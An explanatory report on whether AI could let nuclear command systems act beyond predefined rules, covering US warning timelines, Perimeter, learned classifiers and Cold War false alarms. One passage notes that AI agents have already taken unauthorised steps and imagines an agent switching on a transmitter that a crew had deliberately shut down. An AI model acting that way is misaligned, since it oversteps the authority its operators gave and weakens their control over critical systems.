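# Could AI let nuclear command systems act beyond predefined rules without human oversight?

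## What nuclear command systems do and which parts are already automated

A nuclear command system is the people, sensors, computers, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. Engineers have automated parts of these systems since the Cold War, almost always using rules written in advance.

No single answer is likely to cover a whole nuclear command system, because it has so many parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, air and space systems in the United States alone, spread across several military services. Specialists call the collection NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. The easiest way to see what it does is to follow one warning through it.

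### One warning, from satellite to silo

The US system is the best documented. Only the president can order nuclear use (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025). A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach US territory, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that (Congressional Research Service, *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*, 2024). *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) divides the 30 minutes after a Russian launch into steps for the most hurried case, in which the president fires US land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them.

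Early warning is the part of the system that detects and assesses missile launches. It starts at minute 1, when an infrared satellite detects the rocket's hot plume, which lasts only while the engines burn, four to seven minutes. The data go to warning teams at several sites, chiefly NORAD (the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command) in Colorado, US Strategic Command (which runs the nuclear forces) in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

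By minute 4 the teams at NORAD and Strategic Command have to report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. Besides reading their screens, analysts estimate the scope of the attack and consider whether the international situation makes one plausible, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required.

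If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes 4 and 9 and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that more senior people normally join the call at each stage. In a massive surprise attack, the president would probably join immediately. At minute 9, the head of Strategic Command has about one minute to describe the threat, explain the response options and their consequences, and recommend an option.

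Ground radars pick up the missiles only after this, in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15, and computers use the new tracks to update the predicted points of impact. In the fastest case, the president is already on the line when radar confirms the satellite's warning and, as Knight-Boyle notes, could order a launch without waiting for that confirmation.

Blair gives the president until minute 17, which leaves about seven minutes to deliberate. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, and an issue brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the maximum at twelve. The estimates seem to differ mainly in how much of the half hour they reserve for confirming the attack and for launching afterwards.

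A military aide carries the president's "football", a briefcase that holds a short list of strike plans and the equipment for reaching the command centre. The president can pick a plan, ask Strategic Command to draw up another if time allows, or wait for the attack to land.

Giving the order takes about half a minute. The Pentagon command centre asks the president to prove their identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit". Staff then turn the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and codes for authentication and unlocking. On Blair's timetable, the message goes out between minutes 18 and 20. Missile crews compare its codes with those from their own safes, target and unlock the missiles, and send the launch signals by minute 22. The missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes, and Russian warheads start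 landing at minute 27.

Submarines need about 15 minutes to launch their missiles after receiving the order, by which time the first enemy warheads have landed. This delay matters less than it seems because an attacker is unlikely to find the submarines at sea.

Chambers and colleagues object to this description of the process. They say officials go back and forth between working out what is happening and developing responses, and that a launch is one possible outcome but not the presumed one. A war that began with a limited regional strike might leave hours or days to decide. The minutes Blair describes are best read as the lower bound. Designers built the system for that case, and it is also where the argument for using machines to save time is strongest.

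### Always and never

Every nuclear command system has to meet two demands, which Americans call the "always/never" requirement. In the US, crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*).

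Most of the hardware in the chain serves either the "always" or the "never" demand. To meet "always", aircraft stand ready to take over if an attack destroys the fixed command centres, and one type can launch land-based missiles itself. Very-low-frequency transmitters, which reach submarines under water, serve the same demand. The codes, safes and two-officer crews serve "never".

These two requirements conflict. Each added post that can send an order could also send a wrong one, and each added lock could block a genuine order. A machine that fired on its own would largely satisfy "always", which was the appeal of Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had died.

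Other states face the same demands but have different systems. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes China's system as much simpler than the American or Russian one, with less Cold War equipment to work around. India and Pakistan place authority in bodies chaired by their prime ministers and keep their command hubs close to the political centre.

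### Why warning rests on two kinds of sensor

The main technical guard against false alarms of an attack is a principle called "dual phenomenology". The Congressional Research Service quotes the official wording, which says that warning should draw on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". In practice, these are usually infrared satellites and radars.

The satellite detects heat from a burning engine, while the radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes from a solid object, whether or not the object is hot. Because they measure different things, a natural effect or fault that produces a false reading in one should not affect the other.

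Requiring two independent sensors to agree can make false alarms much rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor gives a false warning in one hour out of every thousand, and that the errors are unrelated. Either sensor alone would raise a false alarm about every six weeks. The chance that both do so in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so this would happen about once in 114 years. The calculation does not hold if the errors have a common cause, in particular a fault in the computers that merge the two streams of data.

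The sources disagree on when the two-sensor principle applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only after two independent sensors have detected the threat. In Blair's timetable, the president hears of the threat several minutes before any radar has reported it. The most likely explanation is that the principle applies to the formal judgement that an attack is under way, but not to the first telephone calls. This fits the description by Chambers and colleagues, in which signals must pass the two-sensor test before officials can treat them as a viable threat.

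### What machines already do

Machines do a good deal of the work in this chain, and they do it at almost every step except the decision. The division of labour in the United States, as far as public sources reveal it, looks roughly like this:

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Scan for heat and radar echoes; raise an alert when a signal crosses a preset threshold | Operate the sensors and receive the alerts |
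| Assessment | Merge sensor data; calculate trajectory, impact point and time to target | Judge whether the warning is genuine and report their confidence |
| Conference | Report the readiness of nuclear forces; display options and consequences | Brief, advise and question |
| Decision | Nothing | The president decides |
| Order | Compose the coded message once the president has decided | Check the president's identity and send the message |
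| Execution | Guide the missiles along preset flight paths | Authenticate the order, select the war plan, unlock and launch |

Much of this description comes from Saltini and colleagues, who say that large parts of the system are classified and that they inferred some of its functions from open documents. They are firm that none of the existing software makes launch decisions.

The automation in nuclear command systems is mostly rule-based. The main public source on this is SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, which traces rule-based programs in US and Soviet command systems back to the Cold War. Today such programs identify missile launches and trajectories and pass the results to human operators for validation. They also help transmit launch orders and target and guide missiles. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025)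 describes missile warning the same way but cites SIPRI, so it is not independent support. The description is consistent with *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), in which US early warning is still "semi-automated" in November 2026 and human operators interpret the incoming data.

Mishra and Reiner give one exception, Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. They class it as machine learning. The current modernisation of US nuclear forces may not add many more such tools. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher expects most upgrades to replace analogue equipment with digital, and thinks machine learning or advanced automation is most likely to be used in planning, in combining intelligence data and in early warning.

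### Rules, models and agents

"Artificial intelligence" covers programs that differ in exactly the respect that matters here, namely how much of their behaviour somebody wrote down beforehand.

A *scripted rule* is an instruction written in advance that determines what the machine does when stated conditions hold, such as "If the heat signal exceeds this value for this many seconds, alert the operator." Engineers can read such a rule and predict its effect. However, SIPRI notes that scripted rules need constant upkeep, because people have to think of new rules for new situations.

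A *learned model* is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns fitted to data. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs on a large set of examples come close to the expected ones. The model then applies those parameters to new data. If the parameters are frozen, a learned model can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, although people sometimes use that word to set rule-based programs apart from learned models. Unlike a rule-based program, a learned model has no readable statement of what it will do that an engineer could check line by line.

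A *perception model* is a learned model that turns sensor data, such as images, infrared or radar returns, into detections, labels or tracks. For example, it might mark a bright point in a series of infrared frames and score how closely the point resembles a missile plume. Engineers usually fix the list of possible labels, and training determines how the model assigns them to data.

A *generative model* is a learned model that produces open-ended output such as text, plans or code. Large language models are the main kind. Developers train them on very large, general datasets and can then adapt them to a specialized field with a much smaller one. Unlike a perception model's labels, a generative model's possible outputs cannot all be listed in advance.

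An *agent* is a generative model that has tools and a goal and chooses its own sequence of steps. An agent checking a missile warning might query a radar log, compare the result with weather data, calculate the trajectory and draft a summary for the duty officer, without anyone having specified that order. Its tools can be perception models or scripted rules, so a real system may well contain all of these.

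### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a machine's action. With a human *in the loop*, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can veto the action. With the human *out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can approve or stop it.

If an action requires a person's approval, it does not happen when nobody responds, but if the person has only a veto, it goes ahead. The time available for the veto is then critical. Seven minutes might be enough to stop a mistaken recommendation, but a few seconds probably would not be.

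Phrases like "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe single steps better than whole systems. A satellite's processing software raises an alert without human approval, so the human is out of the loop at that step, but the analysts who receive the alert can dismiss it. A launch needs the president's order, and US policy is to keep a human in the loop there. Cortino and Murphy report that the United States has complained to the United Nations that "human in the loop" obscures what autonomy means, arguing that many weapons already in common use run with minimal human interaction.

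## What it means to act beyond predefined rules

"In the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role when a machine acts, but not where the action came from. Someone who worries that AI will act "beyond its rules" in nuclear command may mean that nobody approves the machine's actions, that nobody wrote them down, or that nobody permitted them. A safeguard against one of these problems may not prevent another.

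### Four meanings of the phrase

In the mildest case, a machine follows a predefined rule without a person approving the action at that moment. Russia's early-warning system may include an example. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, officers at two command posts probably have to confirm a "missile attack" signal from the satellites, but the signal might go straight to the top of the command system if the number of indications passes a certain minimum. Because people chose that minimum in advance, the machine would still be acting within its rules.

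When a learned model decides whether a rule's condition holds, it applies criteria that nobody wrote down. For example, people might write the rule "if missiles are approaching, alert the duty officer," but the model learns during training which patterns of sensor data count as approaching missiles.

A generative model goes further if it composes a plan or recommendation that nobody listed in advance. By contrast, the designers of VRYAN, a computer program the KGB developed during the Cold War, knew beforehand what it could recommend. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes the program as tracking the balance of Soviet and American forces. It was meant to notify Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to keep the United States from gaining decisive superiority. A generative model with the same intelligence reports might suggest sending a message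 through a neutral government, or striking a target that appears in no existing plan.

Finally, an agent can take a step that its operators did not authorise, as agents have already done in ordinary software work. Suppose officers tell an agent to restore a broken communications link, and it switches on a transmitter that the crew had deliberately shut down. The agent has exceeded its authority, even if the crew could easily have predicted the step. An unforeseen step can still be authorised, as when an agent with permission to consult any database in any order chooses a sequence nobody expected.

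A machine that surprises its users has not necessarily acted beyond predefined rules. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2007 a software fault made eight F-22 fighters lose their navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. The software was still following instructions that programmers had written.

### Automation, autonomy and delegation

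*Automation* means that a machine does work a person would otherwise do. *Autonomy* has no agreed meaning, but Horowitz and colleagues use it for systems that perform tasks on their own, either under human supervision ("supervised autonomy") or without it for a period ("full autonomy"). They apply the word mainly to older, rule-based programs, so an "autonomous system" in this literature may follow predefined rules exactly.

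*Delegation* is a decision by people with authority to let a machine or subordinate act in stated circumstances without asking again. It can involve hardly any automation. For example, Blair (1993) reports in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, US commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Automation can also exist without any delegation of the decision, as when software composes the coded launch message after the president has decided.

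Whether a machine keeps to written rules and whether anyone oversees it are also separate questions. All four combinations are possible:

| | A person can check and stop the action | Nobody can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Within written rules** | Warning software raises an alert when a heat signal crosses a preset threshold, and analysts can dismiss it | A Russian missile that takes off without a flight plan reverts to its wartime target |
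| **Beyond written rules** | A language model drafts a response option that no planner had listed, and officers can reject it | A learned model reroutes command messages around jamming, too fast for an operator to intervene |

The missile example comes from Horowitz and colleagues, who report that Russia programmed its missiles this way when it stopped aiming them at the United States after the Cold War. The rerouting example is hypothetical and extends their suggestion that automation could produce self-repairing communications networks.

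The bottom right corner is not automatically the most dangerous, because the danger depends at least as much on what the machine controls as on how it acquired its behaviour. A learned router that makes a mistake may delay a message, which is serious, but a one-line rule that sends an accidentally launched missile to an American target could start a war.

### Perimeter

Perimeter is a good test of these distinctions because it is the usual example of a machine that could start a nuclear strike, and because some American writers have proposed a US equivalent. The public evidence about it consists mainly of one missile test, a few Soviet documents and the memories of retired officers and engineers.

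On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair reconstructed the exercise from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details. The General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station passed a launch order to a rocket carrying a radio transmitter at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a distant intercontinental missile, which launched from its silo toward a test area in Kamchatka.

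In a war, the radio rockets would fly over the missile fields and send launch orders directly to the silos, even if an attack had destroyed the command posts and cables in between. The rest of the procedure is less certain. Put together, the main accounts give roughly this sequence:

1. Leaders activate the system. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that in peacetime the missile forces are physically incapable of executing a launch order. The political and military leadership first has to issue a "preliminary command", which opens the channels and authorises at least one reserve command post to act under certain conditions.
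2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The retired general Varfolomei Korobushin, formerly deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, listed light, radioactivity and overpressure (the jump in air pressure from a blast) in an interview for Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*.
3. The system tests for loss of contact. On Podvig's account, the reserve post has to establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone. Horowitz and colleagues add a timer, which runs for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour while the system waits for an order to halt.
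4. If no such order comes, launch authority passes to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The radio rockets take off and transmit the launch orders.

Accounts differ even on the first step. Blair describes the General Staff activating the system by sending part of the unlock codes, while Podvig says the preliminary command needs authorisation from the national leadership. The two accounts may be compatible if the General Staff transmits what the leadership has approved. Podvig also reports that one of the designers' criteria for the Soviet command system was that an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

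The bigger dispute is over the role of the people in the bunker. Blair says a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automated. Horowitz and colleagues say the officers make the final decision, as does a 2012 West Hawaii Today article about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the crew has.

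The accounts that include a deciding crew are not fully independent, and much of their detail may come from one man, Yarynich, who was well placed to know. Podvig cites Yarynich's book for the conditions at the reserve post. Horowitz and colleagues rely on a magazine article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson for their account of the crew. Thompson spoke with Yarynich at length, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action*.

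Two Soviet specialists gave opposite answers about whether the Soviet Union ever built a version that required no human decision after activation. One of them, Korobushin, told Hines and colleagues in December 1992 that a system called "Dead Hand" was in place and would launch all remaining missiles without anyone having to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was "not on" and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

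Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and a team of subordinates had designed the sensor trigger. Surikov's institute director and the Communist Party official responsible for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". According to Surikov, Korobushin was the adviser who recommended the rejection.

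Horowitz and colleagues find the same split among other former officials, and point out that some who deny the system existed may be denying only a fully automatic one. The best evidence against the automatic version is a 1985 Soviet document quoted in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's military-industry department, complains that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Belyakov is unlikely to have written this if the system had entered service with the test a few months earlier. The complaint also fits Surikov's account that the industrial side of the party backed the idea and the military rejected it.

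An internal document from the time probably deserves more weight than later memories, although it can show only what was missing in 1985. Podvig goes further and concludes that Soviet command never operated in the automatic mode, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Most likely, the Soviet Union built and tested the radio rockets but did not adopt the automatic trigger. Some of the confusion may come from the word "automatic". The Russian Nuclear Forces Project argues that missiles could leave their silos without help from local crews, but that this has little to do with a machine ordering the launch.

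Information on Perimeter's present state is poor. Blair wrote in 1993 that the system still existed and that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert. In 2025 Podvig thought that the basic Soviet procedures had probably survived but that some details might have changed. RAND, an American research organisation, describes Perimeter as allowing launch without oversight from national leaders, and treats a false indication of attack from it as one of three routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. No public source establishes whether a crew is part of the launch chain today, or how freely it could refuse to launch.

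Despite this uncertainty, Perimeter is easy to place in the table. In every published account, the machinery follows predefined rules. It checks whether it has been activated, compares sensor readings with conditions that engineers chose, and tests whether contact has been lost. No account includes a learned model or a machine that composes plans or exceeds its instructions. Only the officers in the bunker could have gone beyond the written rules. The dispute over Perimeter is therefore about oversight. People oversee the launch if the crew decides whether to fire, but not if there is no crew or it only turns keys.

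### The same rule with a learned classifier

Now suppose a state builds the fully automatic version, keeps its rule word for word, and changes one input. The rule is:

*If leaders have activated the system, and it has detected a nuclear attack, and it has had no contact with the General Staff for a set time, send the launch order.*

In the scripted version, engineers define "detected" themselves. They might scale the readings for light, overpressure and radioactivity from 0 to 1 and require all three to exceed 0.5. In the new version, a learned classifier decides. Real classifiers are far more complicated, but a simple one can show the problem. It multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the results, and reports an attack if the total exceeds 0.6. Engineers choose the 0.6 threshold, and training sets the weights.

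Suppose the three readings always rise and fall together in the training data, at about 0.9 in simulated attacks and about 0.1 the rest of the time. Training might then produce weights of 0.5 for light, 0.3 for overpressure and 0.2 for radioactivity. It might equally produce 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Either set scores every attack at about 0.9 and every quiet period at about 0.1, so both classifiers label all the training data correctly.

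Then a large meteor explodes in the atmosphere. The flash is intense (1.0) and the blast is strong (0.9), but there is no radioactivity (0).

| Detector | Result for the meteor | Attack detected? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted: all three readings above 0.5 | Radioactivity is 0 | No |
| Learned: weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.77 | Yes |
| Learned: weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.38 | No |

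A trained warning system can let a bright flash and a strong blast make up for missing radioactivity, even though nobody decided that it should. Two sets of weights can fit the training data equally well even though only one of them classifies a meteor as a nuclear attack.

The meteor alone would not cause a launch, because the rule also requires a loss of contact. This requirement protects against a false detection only if the two conditions are triggered independently. A heavy conventional bombardment of the capital could produce flashes and blasts while also cutting the lines to the General Staff.

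The system can act beyond its written rules without anyone editing them. The rule names a condition, "attack detected", but the launch depends on which sensor readings satisfy that condition. People chose those readings in the scripted version when they wrote the thresholds, whereas training determines them in the learned version. If engineers retrain the classifier on new data, the system may launch in different circumstances, while the text that leaders approved stays the same. SIPRI notes that some models keep adjusting their parameters after deployment. With such a model, what counts as an "attack" could change while the system was on alert.

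A classifier with frozen parameters is deterministic, so it is itself a rule that existed before the crisis. But "predefined" can mean either fixed or chosen in advance, and the classifier's behaviour is only fixed. That may be enough for an engineer who wants repeatable results, but leaders deciding whether to activate the system also have to know which events they are authorising a launch for.

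Written conditions never cover everything. The engineers who set a limit for overpressure did not think through every possible explosion. With a short script, though, they can work out the answer to a new question by reading it. For example, the interviewer asked about earthquakes, and under the conditions Korobushin listed, shaking without a flash or radioactivity should not count as an attack. With a learned model of realistic size, engineers have to run it to find out how it responds, and they can do this only for events that somebody thinks of trying. The contrast is less sharp for very large conventional programs. Horowitz and colleagues put the software of the F-35 fighter at over 20 million lines, too many for one person to keep in mind. But programmers can still, at least in principle, trace a particular result to particular instructions and change them.

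A harder objection is that human judgement is not written down either. If a duty officer decides whether an attack has occurred, the system already depends on discretion that its written rules don't specify. Replacing the officer with a classifier would transfer that discretion to a machine. The officer can consider whether a war is under way or whether the readings make sense together, while the classifier has only the inputs its designers connected. Replacing a scripted threshold with a classifier, by contrast, would create discretion where there had been none.

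What happens after the classifier answers also matters. With a duty crew like the one Horowitz and colleagues describe, a false "yes" would help give launch authority to a few officers who had lost contact with Moscow and whose equipment indicated a nuclear attack. It would not launch anything by itself, because the officers could still refuse.

### Deciding and executing an earlier decision

A machine carries out an earlier human decision if people chose in advance what should happen in each kind of situation, and the machine only identifies which situation it is in, using a method they specified. The machine makes its own decision if it settles a question they left open. One test is to describe a situation to the people who activated the system and ask them what the system will do. If they or their engineers can work out the answer from what they approved, the machine is carrying out their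 decision, even if it acts an hour after they die.

By this test, a scripted Perimeter would have carried out a decision already made. That does not make it safe, because a standing order removes the chance to reconsider, which Soviet leaders might have wanted. Podvig writes that they might not have retaliated against a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. A script allows for such a case only if its writers anticipated it.

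The timing of the human decision also matters. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing the preliminary command was "not prohibitively high" because the command is not a launch order. Leaders could send it on an uncertain warning and wait for confirmation. According to former Soviet officers cited by Horowitz and colleagues, Perimeter's purpose was to relieve leaders of the pressure to launch before they were sure. But this precaution works only if someone decides later whether to launch. In a fully automatic system, the preliminary command could be the last human decision, and leaders would have made it on evidence too weak to justify a launch.

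If the system contains a learned classifier, the leaders have decided less than they may think, because they have decided only to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and the classifier determines whether one has occurred. The American commanders in Blair's account would have had to make a similar judgement with only broad conditions to guide them, but their superiors could at least have asked them beforehand what they would count as an attack, and why.

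## What learned perception could add to missile warning

A state might reasonably let a learned classifier judge whether an attack is under way if the classifier made fewer mistakes than the scripted rules it replaced. Scripted warning systems have made alarming mistakes, but the most serious American ones came from faults in computers downstream of the sensors, so better perception would not have prevented them.

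### How scripted warning works

Warning software puts each signal through a series of tests. The first usually picks out points that an infrared satellite measures as brighter than a preset threshold. The software then compares the signal with the signatures of known missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators who investigated the American system, wrote in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that it used signatures recorded from earlier Soviet launches.

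The last test concerns the missile's path. Once a ballistic missile's engine stops, the missile coasts under gravity, so its position and velocity at that moment largely determine where it will land. Before then, the software can only project a "fan", the area the missile might reach.

Each test involves a compromise. A lower brightness threshold catches fainter launches but also lets in more fires, reflections and other clutter. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem". The problem remained in 2011, when US Strategic Command issued the instruction examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). The instruction, which later rules may have replaced, lists aurora, solar glare and interference as background that can resemble a launch. Operators can adjust how many anomalous reports the system produces, but the possibility of such reports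 "can never be eliminated".

The best setting depends on the consequences of a false report. Short-range missiles in a regional war arrive so quickly that US commanders overseas chose faster warning and accepted more false reports. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires unambiguous warning. Hayes notes that the same satellites and ground stations provide both kinds of warning.

### What a learned detector changes

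An engineer writing a signature test chooses which features of the signal matter and sets a limit for each. A learned detector can weigh many features together, including combinations that no engineer thought of. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software of this kind for the US Space Force. According to Agahi, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile, in order to reduce false tracks.

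Learned detectors may help most with targets that are faint or can manoeuvre, such as hypersonic glide vehicles. A rocket carries the glider up and releases it to fly through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The glider is much dimmer than the rocket's bright plume. It can also turn, so the free-fall calculation no longer predicts its target. Because it flies lower than a ballistic missile, the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radars for longer.

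Software can detect a faint object by adding many images together. If a glider's heat signal is only as strong as the random noise in a single infrared frame, adding 25 frames along the glider's path multiplies the signal by 25 but the noise by only 5, the square root of 25, so the glider stands out. This works only if the software adds the frames along the right path. Gravity largely determines a ballistic missile's path, so the software has few to try, but a manoeuvring glider could take a vast number. A model trained on many flights could limit the search to the likely paths.

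The third possible gain is fusion, or combining data from many sensors. The clearest example already in use is NORAD's Pathfinder, which has about 300 sensors. C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021) quotes General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, saying that operators were using it "today". Host reports in *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* that it takes in raw radar data. Kinetica's contract was worth up to $100 million over five years. Mishra and Reiner still listed Pathfinder in 2025.

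NORAD tested Pathfinder by replaying sensor data from a day in 2015 when a gyrocopter, a very small rotor aircraft, landed in central Washington. Pathfinder easily found the gyrocopter, which none of the separate systems had fully picked up at the time. This is decent evidence that fusion can recover a target from data people had ignored, but weak evidence about missile warning, because the target was a slow aircraft and NORAD knew it was there. VanHerck's account also gives no count of false detections.

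The Pentagon is now looking for more ambitious tools, and Peck (2026) described one such search in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, published on 11 September 2026. In a notice titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that combines radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports. New data must reach the operator's display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The software should attach a confidence score to each alert and keep track of where the data came from. Its output is meant for both people and "automated command-and-control" systems. Proposals were due on 24 September.

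Work on defences against hypersonic missiles is at a similarly early stage. In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit asked for low-cost sensors that could track hypersonic and ballistic missiles and tell decoys from real threats. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports that the unit wants to demonstrate them in orbit within two years. MeriTalk gives the project's name as "Sensors and Seekers for Fire Control", which makes clear that its purpose is to guide interceptors. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Space Force's Space Systems Command made 20 agreements with 12 companies for space-based interceptors, which it aims to demonstrate by 2028. It argues that defences against fast, manoeuvring missiles need AI.

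These notices show what the Pentagon wants to buy, but not how well any of it will work. Most of the hypersonic effort also serves missile defence, where a false alarm might waste an interceptor. A detector good enough for missile defence could still be far too unreliable to help justify a nuclear launch.

### Seven years of warning conferences

When a signal was ambiguous, American duty officers discussed it on a conference call. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference. In a *missile display conference*, the officers evaluated the signal. If the threat seemed possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A *missile attack conference* would add the president.

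Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives NORAD's own counts:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
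| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats and raised six matters to the second level, threat assessment. Hart and Goldwater wrote in October 1980 that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. There were no threat assessments in the next three years, which suggests that nobody convened one then either.

The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the criteria for calling a conference, so it does not mean that the system was getting worse. Better detection can add to people's work, because more sensitive sensors pick up more events that people have to explain.

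Conferences also miss some errors. NORAD representatives told Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications faults might send out false information two or three times a year, although NORAD had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the warning system reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, an aide to the president's national security adviser, received a call about it at four in the morning and later described the experience as "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

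In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of their training. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told the national security adviser the next day that one missile's projected fan, the area where it could land, covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. This projection was enough to prompt a threat assessment conference.

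In these two cases, the sensors detected something real, but the software misidentified it or miscalculated where it was going. A learned model might have done better, especially with the rocket body, whose orbit should have looked very different from the path of a missile just leaving the water.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles) and the Pentagon all showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), the attack was a simulation from test software that engineers were running on NORAD's computers, and it somehow reached the live warning displays. NORAD could never reproduce exactly how this happened. It had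 previously asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning was very probably false almost from the start. The sensors themselves were reporting no launches. A learned detector reading the same computer's data might well have assigned a higher probability to an attack than the officers did, because developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks and the data came from one.

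The June 1980 fault was even further from the sensors. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the result to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first error, the display showed 2,020 missiles that the early-warning radars had supposedly detected. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had apparently landed.

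According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own warning screen had stayed clear because its data arrived by another route. Even so, the precautions continued, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

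The same component had already produced a six-second false display on 28 May, and it failed again on 6 June, despite a software change that was supposed to catch the error. NORAD then removed missile counts from the test message and added a display of what it was sending to everyone else. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the crews. These simple scripted checks address the fault better than a more perceptive detector could.

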